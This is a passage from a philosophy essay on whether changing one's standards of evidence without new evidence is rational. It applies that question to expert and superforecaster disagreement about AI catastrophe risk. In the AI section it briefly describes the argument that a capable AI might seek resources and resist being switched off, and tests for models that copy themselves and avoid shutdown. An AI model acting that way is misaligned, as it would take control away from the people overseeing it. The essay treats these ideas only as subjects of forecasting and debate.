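Admitting all twenty is fair only if all twenty are equally relevant to the dam, and Ruth and Owen disagree about whether they are. They could try to settle this by looking at how well success on one sort of question has predicted success on another, but they would then need to agree on a fair test of that.

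### Whether this is just a broader old standard

A more basic objection to the calculation is that a weighted average of two priors is itself a prior. If Ruth began by giving A a weight of 0.95 and B a weight of 0.05, her standards were the mixture, not A alone, and the mixture already determined that she would rely mostly on B after seeing ten answers like these. She learned from the evidence by conditionalizing on it, but her prior stayed the same, so she didn't switch standards. Since the mixture is also immodest, she approved of this way of responding to the evidence from the beginning. The supposedly neutral test therefore seems to reduce to the requirement that the change be acceptable by the old standards, with a broader idea of what those standards were.

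This objection succeeds against the calculation. It also has some force against Levi, since Ruth needs a reason she already accepts before she retreats to common ground. Seipel (2015), in *In defense of the rationality of traditions*, describes a similar charge by critics of MacIntyre, who argue that his test either conflicts with his own view that all standards belong to some tradition or depends on the standards of his particular tradition. Seipel thinks they are mistaken, but the charge is at least hard to answer when one side sees no value in explaining a rival's failures, because that side would have no reason to accept the test.

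But MacIntyre and Taylor don't require Ruth to approve of the switch in advance. In the example of the three failed dams, she knew by her old standards that she had a problem, but she understood why the record had misled her only after learning to see it as Owen does. Her old standards might have approved the switch if someone had shown her the explanation earlier, but requiring that is weaker than requiring approval beforehand, and it allows some good changes that nobody could have approved when they made them. The view also doesn't favour the old standards, because whatever both sets accept belongs equally to the new ones. An opponent could just as well object that the view amounts to approval afterwards.

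Ruth's original switch, in which she learned nothing new and had no earlier failures to explain, shows that the views differ. The switch was wrong by her old standards and right by her new ones. What the two sets share doesn't settle how often sound dams get alarming reports, so it doesn't settle whether the switch was right. Someone who judges only by the common ground has to suspend judgment about whether she improved until somebody checks the archive.

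## Whether the cause of the switch and the person's past opinions matter

While they wait for the archive, the rest of the board might ask why Ruth changed her mind. Suppose she joined a reading group because it meets on Tuesdays, and its members love clever theoretical arguments and find statistics dull. If she had joined the town's other reading group, which is full of statisticians, her credence would still be 0.02.

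In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses the title phrase for factors like this, which affect a belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which depend only on meaning, and synthetic truths, which also depend on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, but it is hard to say what he should have done about it. Where people grew up influences nearly everyone's political and religious beliefs, and few of these beliefs would survive if every such influence discredited them.

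### Irrational or just false

Schoenfield starts with an easy case, which she calls DRUG. You solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, put a drug in your coffee that makes people get such problems wrong nearly every time. You should clearly become less sure of your answer. You can't argue that you got the answer right and so can't have had the drug, because that relies on the reasoning the drug may have spoiled. You have to set that reasoning aside and ask how well you would have expected to do.

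Schoenfield points out that there are two ways of doing badly, and so two principles that might explain the case:

- **Rational Independence:** if, setting aside your reasoning about a claim, you reasonably think there is a significant chance that it would lead you to an irrational belief, you should become much less confident in your conclusion.
- **Truth Independence:** the same, but with "false" in place of "irrational".

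Both principles imply the right response in DRUG, but they have different implications in a case Schoenfield calls COMMUNITY. Someone who grew up among religious people has thought hard about the arguments for God and finds them convincing. They then learn that if they had grown up elsewhere, they would have rejected the same arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield assumes that both beliefs would have been rational. If so, the believer has no reason to worry under Rational Independence, because either upbringing would have led to a rational belief. They do have a reason under Truth Independence, because once they set aside their reasoning about God, they have no grounds for expecting their community to have taught them the truth.

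To choose between the principles, Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who sits in a cave, free of outside influence, and comes to believe in God after weighing the arguments. He knows that someone could rationally reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no reason to expect that he will reach the true belief. Truth Independence therefore requires him to give up his belief too, even though no irrelevant cause influenced him. Schoenfield concludes that a permissivist must reject this principle, since it would rule out belief in every case known to be permissive.

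On this view, if 0.02 and 0.40 are both rational, Ruth needn't worry that she has her credence only because she was free on a Tuesday. But this reassures her only if she still accepts that her old standards were rational. If she now thinks that relying on base rates is irrational, she must also think that she could easily have ended up irrational by joining the other group, and Rational Independence gives her a reason for doubt.

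Schoenfield is also less confident about influences that come later in life. The standards that people absorb as children shape how they think about almost everything, so they probably fit together. A graduate student who picks up a new standard may, without noticing, hold a belief that conflicts with the rest of their standards, and that would be irrational. Schoenfield thinks Cohen may have been in this position. Ruth may be in it too, since she changed as an adult. If she still trusts base rates over theory when she chooses a surgeon or insures her house, her new way of reading engineers' reports may be a lapse rather than a new set of standards.

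### Evidence of any kind of error

Vavova agrees that people can violate their own standards, and sees this as one reason permissivism doesn't remove the worry about irrelevant influences. But she thinks irrationality is only one of the errors such an influence can reveal. She imagines a volunteer who reads some data and becomes convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenters then write that they showed half the volunteers hidden images that made them misread the data. The volunteer now has a 50 per cent chance of having been in that half, and can't dismiss this by saying, "Pets do help, and I was lucky enough to see it."

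Vavova holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, inaccurate or unreliable, and "independent" means not resting on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stronger demand that people have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand when a sceptic calls all their beliefs into question at once.

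By this test, Cohen should probably have lost confidence. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, yet they produced opposite opinions, so there was an error somewhere and it could have been his. He could have kept his belief if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic and their students more likely to copy them.

Ruth's position is similar. Before she joined the reading group, she would have said that its members and the statisticians were equally good judges of dams, so she can't now assume she was lucky enough to join the group with the right approach to engineers' reports. But that doesn't mean she should go back to 0.02, because she may have picked up her trust in base rates just as casually. Vavova says only that people should revise "accordingly", as far as they can, and if neither group has the better claim, that suggests a credence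 somewhere between theirs.

Schoenfield could object that Vavova's principle has the same problem as Truth Independence. The man in the cave knows that an equally rational person would disagree with him, so he too can infer that there is an error somewhere and that it may be his. If that is a good independent reason to revise, then people can't keep their beliefs in known permissive cases. Vavova thinks that most permissivists can accept her principle, but this seems true only if they don't go as far as Schoenfield, who claims that people may knowingly hold one of two opposed and equally rational beliefs. The disagreement is then mostly a repeat of the arbitrariness objection, which the irrelevant cause only makes more vivid.

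In *Dynamic Permissivism*, Podgorski imagines a scientist who finds two sets of standards that lead to opposite beliefs and tosses a coin to decide which one to give a child. When the child grows up and learns about this, it is little comfort that their belief looks good by the standards they were given. Podgorski thinks this case differs from one in which the scientist implants the belief directly only in being more elaborate. Schoenfield has to say that if both sets of standards are rational, the adult may carry on as before, which is consistent but hard to believe.

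A milder response is to recheck the evidence. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes a historian of medicine, the daughter of a prominent communist, who finds documents showing that Soviet doctors stopped an outbreak of plague. A friend tells her that her upbringing may have biased her. Yarandi thinks this is worrying, but not clearly worrying enough to require her to give up her belief. It does give her a reason to check the documents again, though she wouldn't deserve blame if she didn't. Ruth could likewise keep 0.40 for now and help search the archive.

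### Reasoning as an instrument

Schoenfield returns to evidence about the causes of one's own reasoning in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025). A pilot flying from London to Philadelphia wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles, and her credence that she does is 0.5. She reads the dials, thinks it through and rationally becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at interpreting such readings. The warning is wrong, but she has every reason to trust it. Many philosophers think that her credence should return to about 0.5.

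Bayesians have trouble explaining why. Before take-off, the pilot didn't think that the state of her brain affected how much fuel a given reading indicates. So if she conditionalizes her original prior on both the dials and the warning, she will stay confident.

One possible solution is for her to treat her reasoning as an instrument, like a thermometer. Suppose an instrument answers "yes" or "no" and is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true. Someone whose credence was *p* before the instrument answered "yes" should then move to

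pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.9, the new credence is 0.9. If *r* is only 0.5, the new credence is *p*, so the answer makes no difference. The pilot would therefore return to her original credence if she learned that her reasoning is no better than chance.

Schoenfield argues that this can't work if the instrument's answer is a judgment about what the evidence supports. To end up back at 0.5, the pilot must have begun with the view that the dials alone support neither conclusion. But then she should never have accepted the judgment that they support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. Schoenfield suggests that the answer is instead about what the pilot would think after careful reflection. Normally she treats her reflective opinion as an expert's, but she stops when she hears about the oxygen. Schoenfield offers this as a model of what people do when they lose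 confidence in their reasoning, not as a theory of ideal rationality.

If Ruth treated her time in the reading group as an instrument that was no better than chance, she would return to 0.02, which seems to favor her old standards. But if she also came to distrust the way she first read the report, she would have to return to 0.01, her credence without the report. Either way, she gives her earlier credence a special role, which some philosophers deny it has.

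### Whether earlier opinions bind

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden holds that what people ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what they believed at other times. He adds that their beliefs about their own past or future opinions should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's opinions. So when Ruth remembers that she was once at 0.02, she should respond much as she would to the news that an equally well-informed colleague is at 0.02.

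Hedden argues partly from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York destroys a woman's body and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. They can work out what the copy in Los Angeles should believe without settling this, because it depends only on what evidence she has. But conditionalization tells people to update their own earlier credences, so whether it constrains the copy depends on whether she is the same person as the original.

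Hedden takes another case, about memory, from Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss decides whether a traveller will reach Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. The guardians will replace any memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. The traveller goes by the mountains and is certain of this on the way. Hedden argues that the traveller's confidence should drop to 0.5 on arrival, because they would seem to remember mountains whichever way they had come. Conditionalization would keep them certain, since they have learned nothing new about the route. This is a good objection to conditionalization as a complete theory, but it has little bearing on Ruth's case, because she still has all her evidence and weighs it differently, while the traveller can no longer rely on a piece of theirs.

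The best-known argument on the other side is about betting. Suppose a bookmaker can foresee Ruth's switch. When her probability that the dam will fail is 0.02, she will sell him for $2 a ticket that pays $100 if it fails. When her probability is 0.40, she will buy the ticket back for $40. She then loses $38 whether or not the dam fails. Hedden replies that this shows she is irrational only if one already assumes that a person's opinions at different times must fit together. The bookmaker could also buy the ticket from Ruth for $2 and sell a matching one to Owen for $40. Together they would be sure to lose $38, but nobody would call either of them irrational for that.

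Still, people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden's example is Frank, a physicist who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and tea, without any new evidence. Hedden uses uniqueness to explain what is wrong with Frank. Frank's evidence supports the same attitude all day, so for most of the day he must hold an attitude it doesn't support. People who always believe what their evidence supports will keep the same opinions as long as their evidence stays the same, so they need no separate rule about stability.

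If permissivism is true, Hedden's fallback position is that people should not, at any given time, plan or be disposed to abandon their present credences, but they may change their minds. Ruth could then keep a credence of 0.40 if she drifted into it, but she should not have planned the change. This is close to Schoenfield's advice about the pill, and it conflicts with Ye's view that Ruth may plan a switch.

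In *Don't stop believing*, Carr (2015) argues, against views like Hedden's, that some norms of rationality are fundamentally about how beliefs fit together over time. Carr describes the traditional Bayesian picture as having two requirements. At any one time, a person's credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the evidence. Over time, the person should keep their old certainties and conditionalize on what they learn. Ruth may satisfy the first requirement before and after her switch, but she breaks the second, because her credence rises twentyfold even though she has learned nothing.

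It is less clear what she should do next. Hedden distinguishes a narrow and a wide form of norms over time. In the narrow form, if Ruth had the old standards before, she ought to have them now, so she should go back to 0.02. In the wide form, she ought not to have the old standards at one time and different ones later. She has already violated that norm, and going back would be a second unexplained change. Only the narrow form requires her to return to the old standards after the switch, and it would do so even if they had been foolish.

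### Norms about reasoning

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants Hedden that what people should believe at a given moment may depend only on their state of mind at that moment. But he denies that this is all there is to rationality. He compares inferring that it is to concluding, as in Zeno's paradox of the arrow, that an arrow never moves because it doesn't change position at any single instant. Reasoning, too, takes time, and people can do it well or badly.

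He thinks that norms over time should apply to processes such as reasoning, not just to changes of credence. Repeated lightning strikes to the head might give someone exactly the credences that conditionalization requires, but the person would not have reasoned well. So on this view the cause of a change matters, even when the resulting credences are the same.

Hedden could accept norms about reasoning as long as they are secondary, so that good reasoning is whatever tends to give people the beliefs their evidence supports. Michael Titelbaum, in *Continuing on* (2015), suggests instead that changing beliefs without new evidence undermines reasoning that necessarily takes time. If Ruth changed how she weighed evidence halfway through a 10,000-page file, for instance, she could not safely combine her notes on the two halves. This is a good reason not to switch in the middle of an inquiry, but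 a weaker one against a single switch between inquiries. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, goes further and argues that rational people need not always proportion their beliefs to their evidence, because that rule conflicts with convincing norms about how beliefs should change.

Podgorski's *Dynamic Permissivism* adds norms about when to reconsider a question. People don't have time to rethink everything whenever they learn something slightly relevant. Suppose that Ruth, still at 0.02, gets a reading from a gauge on the dam every month for twenty years. Each reading is independent of the others and only 2 per cent more probable if the dam will fail than if it will hold. Together, the 240 readings multiply the odds of failure by about 116, which would take her to 0.70. If she had received them all at once, she would have had to reconsider. Since they came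 one at a time, Podgorski would say that she may rationally go on believing that the dam will hold.

### A pill, a cult, a degree and slow drift

Suppose Ruth's standards could have changed in any of four ways. A pill takes her to 0.40 overnight. A cult whose leader teaches that alarming reports are never false takes her to 0.99. A degree in soil mechanics, with examinations on old dams whose fate is known, takes her to 0.40. In the fourth case, she comes to trust engineers slightly more each year, for no reason she could name, and reaches 0.40 after twenty years. Assume the cult's standards are irrational and, if permissivism is true, the others are rational. None of the philosophers in the table discusses all four cases, so the verdicts are what their premises seem to imply about whether Ruth may keep the resulting opinion.

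| Position | Pill | Cult | Degree | Drift | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenfield | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if her standards still fit together | A cause matters only if it may have made her irrational |
| Vavova | No | No | Yes | Not if she has independent evidence of error | A cause matters if it may have led to any kind of error |
| Hedden | If 0.40 fits her evidence | No | If 0.40 fits her evidence | If 0.40 fits her evidence | Only her present evidence and state of mind matter |
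| Carr | No | No | As far as she learned something | No | Beliefs should change in response to evidence |
| Podgorski | No | No | Yes | Until she has reason to reconsider | The quality of her reasoning matters |

The degree is a good way for Ruth to change methods because it lets her compare how often her old and new methods were right about the dams in the examinations. She can count the results without trusting either method. Hedden can instead approve of the degree because she now has more evidence. On his view, a pill that left her with the same memories and understanding would be just as good.

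All five positions reject the cult, but Ruth may not be able to apply them once she belongs to it. She can use Vavova's principle only if she has some beliefs that the leader hasn't influenced, such as what she knows about how charismatic people win followers. Vavova considers a version of Cohen's case in which everything Cohen believes rests on the disputed distinction. Her principle doesn't require him to revise his beliefs, because he has no independent ground from which to assess himself. Vavova intends this limit to keep ordinary doubt separate from scepticism, but it would also excuse a convert whose leader had reinterpreted everything, so a complete conversion would be harder to criticise than a partial one.

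Slow drift is a problem for anyone who relies on people to refuse bad switches. If Ruth's odds on failure rise by the same proportion each year, her credence goes from 0.02 to only about 0.024 in the first year. By her standards at the time, she should expect this step to add about 0.00001 to her Brier loss. The expected additions for all twenty years, each calculated by that year's standards, total about 0.010. Going straight to 0.40 would add 0.144 by her original standards, about fourteen times as much. A person who resists only changes with a large expected loss by their standards at the time would refuse the pill but let the drift happen, and would end up at 0.40 anyway.

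## Applying the views to a switch of standards about AI risk

Ruth at first trusted the record of similar dams over an engineer's argument, and Owen did the reverse. People disagree in a similar way about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Their credences are even further apart than Ruth's and Owen's, and researchers have recorded what happened when the two sides tried to persuade each other.

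### Two sets of standards

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, as car insurers do; by calculating it from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts; or by pointing to a good forecasting record. They think none of these works for human extinction from AI. They find no past events similar enough to supply a base rate, and no tested theory of how people might build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. And a forecaster who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting something so different.

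They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities, which is different from saying that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, rejects their conclusion and argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy.

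People who put the risk near zero therefore need a further reason, and many point to how slowly societies usually change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. In slides about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the later stages in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. Sceptics often add that a slow process would give people time to notice dangers and respond.

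People who are more worried usually reply that base rates are a poor guide to something that would change the world so radically. They give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One is that an AI system will probably achieve its goal more easily, whatever the goal is, if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A very capable system might therefore seek both, even if nobody intended it to. Worried people also extrapolate trends, for instance in computing power, and cite the precedent of human beings, whose arrival drove many large mammals to extinction.

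Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that both sides agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something more intelligent than they are. One participant in the study said the two sides choose different starting points. Sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list everything that must go right for it to survive.

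This choice can matter more than any disagreement about the items on the list. Suppose each of four things has an independent 0.3 probability of going wrong. If a catastrophe requires all four to go wrong, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. If survival requires all four to go right, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. Two people who agree about every item could therefore give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than ninety.

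### How each side explains the other's error

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worried about AI risk have mostly influenced one another. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Among AI safety researchers, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters might also lean towards high estimates, because people who worry about extinction have more reason to take up forecasting.

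Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's record would not reveal this kind of bias. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, except that one of them never reports less than 1 per cent. On the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead. (This assumes that they forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 80,000 would be enough, but hardly anyone has a record that long either.)

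The example shows how hard it is to tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. A credence of 0.20 is easier to test. If someone gave twenty comparable events a probability of 0.20 each and none of them happened, that result would have had only about a 1 per cent chance by their own estimates. No such test is possible here because there are no comparable events, so the argument depends on the missing reference class after all.

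Worried people, for their part, think sceptics are mistaken because they are attached to base rates from technologies that were nothing like AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Both explanations could be partly right, since some people join a worried community and others prefer not to worry. But we can't tell from either one who is mistaken. A person needs to explain why others believe something false only after deciding that it is false, and here they have to decide that by their own standards. Someone who changes sides can also adopt the other side's explanation of their old view.

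### The 2023 experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together, first in a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

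The participants may not have engaged deeply enough. To find out, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants debated online whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally lasting collapse of civilisation) by 2100. They also summarised each other's views in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

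By the end, each group could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

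The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might bring the groups together. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 1 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7.

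Most of that small effect would come from a negative answer. The sceptic in this pair gave an estimate of 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant 22.9 per cent. If the tests found the dangerous abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly any more so. If the tests found nothing, the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

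Sceptics could hardly have expected the answer to any question to change their credence much. By the reflection principle, someone whose credence is 0.001 can't consistently give themselves more than a one-in-ten chance of later reaching 0.01. So the failure to find a decisive question doesn't prove that the sceptics were stubborn, though it suggests that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh evidence rather than what will happen in the next few years.

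The groups agreed about more than one might expect from their headline estimates. They gave almost the same probability, 90 and 88 per cent, that AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields will be developed by 2100. The median sceptic gave AI a 30 per cent chance of severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave it 40 per cent. But the researchers chose the study's 22 participants for their disagreement, so the study can't show how common either set of standards is.

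### Scores and later forecasts

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
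|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them, so the evidence is probably much weaker than that. The largest ratio for any single outcome is less than 4 to 1.

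The experts did worse on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, or one that assumed no change.

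The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held a particular view about extinction, and found that they didn't. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel in the spring of 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's importance more than experts had. Panellists rated that importance on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform leading professionals in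 every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

### Which claims recent progress tests

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date are a fair test by both sets of standards. When a system reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad, people who gave this a 2 per cent chance can see that the result counts against their forecasting, whether or not they like theoretical arguments. The superforecasters' answers in 2026 suggest that many of them have responded to such results. They even expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030.

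People can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. In the same survey, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. Learning that it will arrive sooner might worry them more, but they doubted that such a system would want to kill everyone or be able to, and they thought people would probably stop it.

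Participants in that study estimated how likely AI was to solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The median sceptic put the probability at 20 per cent and the median concerned participant at 10 per cent. If AI did solve one, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's would be 20 per cent. By their own forecasts, then, even this much progress in AI would give neither side much reason to change its mind about the risk.

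Those were ten-minute forecasts, and people may misjudge how they will react to events. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet several became less worried during the study because of growing political attention. So real people may have changed their views more in 2026 than they would have predicted in 2023.

It is also unclear whether progress on tests bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about AI as a normal technology. In his slides, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and useful products, and a mathematical proof doesn't show how fast a hospital will change its procedures. Faster economic growth would be better evidence, but the participants in the 2023 study disagreed about what it would show. Ten said that a year of world growth above 15 per cent would raise their estimate of the risk, eight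 said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. METR (2025) found similar disagreement about what to infer from measurements of AI's ability to do AI research.

The recent record is evidence against one norm that sceptics have used, "expect AI to improve as slowly as most technologies do", and gives some support to extrapolating trends. It gives much less support to long arguments about what goals an AI system would have, because extrapolating a trend is a different skill from working out the goals of a machine that nobody has built. Someone could therefore change how they forecast AI progress and still distrust the theoretical case for catastrophe.

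### Moving in either direction

Suppose Nadia starts with the sceptics' standards and a credence of 0.0012 that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Felix starts with the concerned group's standards and a credence of 0.20. Without learning anything new, each switches to the other's standards, so they swap credences. To make the same change by conditionalization, Nadia would have needed evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and Felix would have needed equally strong evidence against a catastrophe.

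The main positions seem to have these implications:

| Position | Nadia becomes concerned | Felix becomes sceptical | What could make the verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of standards is correct | An improvement if the evidence supports a high credence | An improvement if the evidence supports a low credence | A claim about what the evidence supports |
| The old standards must approve | Refuse beforehand | Refuse beforehand | A reason to think that one change depends on the truth |
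| Neither standpoint has priority | Allowed if she knows that both credences are rational | Allowed on the same condition | A reason to think that one credence is irrational |
| The new standards can vindicate the switch | Can approve afterwards | Can approve afterwards | An old success that one of the new outlooks can't explain |
| Common ground decides | Only as far as shared tests support it | Only as far as shared tests support it | A view about which tests are relevant |
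| The cause matters | Doubtful if the cause was unreliable | Doubtful if the cause was unreliable | Evidence that one community is less reliable |

Even someone who knew the correct credence might not be able to say whether Felix or Nadia had improved. Suppose the evidence supports 0.05. Calculated from that credence, the expected Brier loss is higher than the minimum by about 0.002 for a credence of 0.0012 and 0.023 for a credence of 0.20, so Felix has improved. On the logarithmic score, the extra losses are about 0.14 and 0.09, so Nadia has improved. The Brier score depends on the difference between two credences, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to their ratio. A defender of uniqueness would need to say whether the difference or the ratio matters more when the probabilities are this small.

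By their old standards, Nadia and Felix each expect the switch to add about 0.04 to their Brier loss, so both should refuse it. But they needn't refuse to talk to the other side. The sceptics in the 2023 study read essays about AI risk, questioned experts and argued for weeks, and their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. A new job among people who all agree might be a greater danger for both Nadia and Felix.

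The verdict is less strict if Nadia and Felix don't have exact credences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side, nothing on two others and three sides you can't see. You can say that the chance of a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6 without choosing a number in between. If Nadia and Felix each had a range of credences about AI risk that included both 0.0012 and 0.20, their old standards might not rule out settling on either number.

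After the switch, Nadia and Felix can each pass van Fraassen's test by explaining why their old standards used to work, and neither has to deny the other's successes. Nadia can say that base rates are a good guide to ordinary technologies but not to one that may become more intelligent than its makers. Felix can say that trends predict test scores well but not what a whole society will do.

MacIntyre's test, which requires the new view to explain an admitted failure of the old one, gives Nadia some support. If she once shared the superforecasters' low estimate for the Olympiad, her old standards failed by their own measure, and she can explain that she took her base rates from technologies that improved more slowly. This failure justifies changing her forecasts of AI progress, but not the whole move to 0.20. Felix could use the same test if harmless progress continued for longer, because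 he would then have a failure of his old standards to explain. The concerned participants said they would be less worried if tests of AI systems had still found no dangerous abilities by 2030.

If Nadia and Felix look into why they changed, they may both find that they had changed friends. In the 2023 study, the most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether leading researchers on AI alignment, who try to give AI systems the right goals, would become less worried, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from that. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. Doing so is reasonable, but Vavova would still want Nadia and Felix to have some independent reason for thinking the people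 they now trust are the better judges.

### Principles that favour one direction

Several familiar arguments support one switch and not the other, but each depends on a premise that someone on the other side could question.

A precautionary argument in Nadia's favour is that failing to prevent a catastrophe would be far worse than taking needless precautions. That may be a good reason for her to support precautions, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more probable. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said that policy should be the same for a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as for a 25 per cent chance. Someone who agrees can act on the risk without changing their standards.

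A more technical argument for Nadia uses the logarithmic score, on which her switch adds about 0.22 to her expected loss and Felix's adds about 0.85 to his. The argument works only if this is the right score and a person should avoid whichever switch looks worse from its own starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the score penalizes low estimates so heavily that it encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range.

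They also have an argument that favours Felix, at least in public life. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to give those people reasons they couldn't reasonably reject, and a guess about extinction isn't such a reason. This premise is about political legitimacy, so an official with a credence of 0.20 could accept it and refuse to base regulation on that credence without giving the credence up.

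Their claim about echo chambers favours Felix more directly, because it concerns what is true. It assumes that worried communities distort judgment more than sceptical ones do. If the distortion were severe and affected forecasts of every kind, the most worried people in the 2022 tournament should have been less accurate on short-term questions. The institute found no such pattern, but a bias that affects only beliefs about extinction would not show up in those scores.

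The record on AI progress favours Nadia if skill at predicting what AI can do carries over to predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. The lack of correlation doesn't support this premise either, though the test covered only about three years. Many more of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute hopes to learn then whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction.
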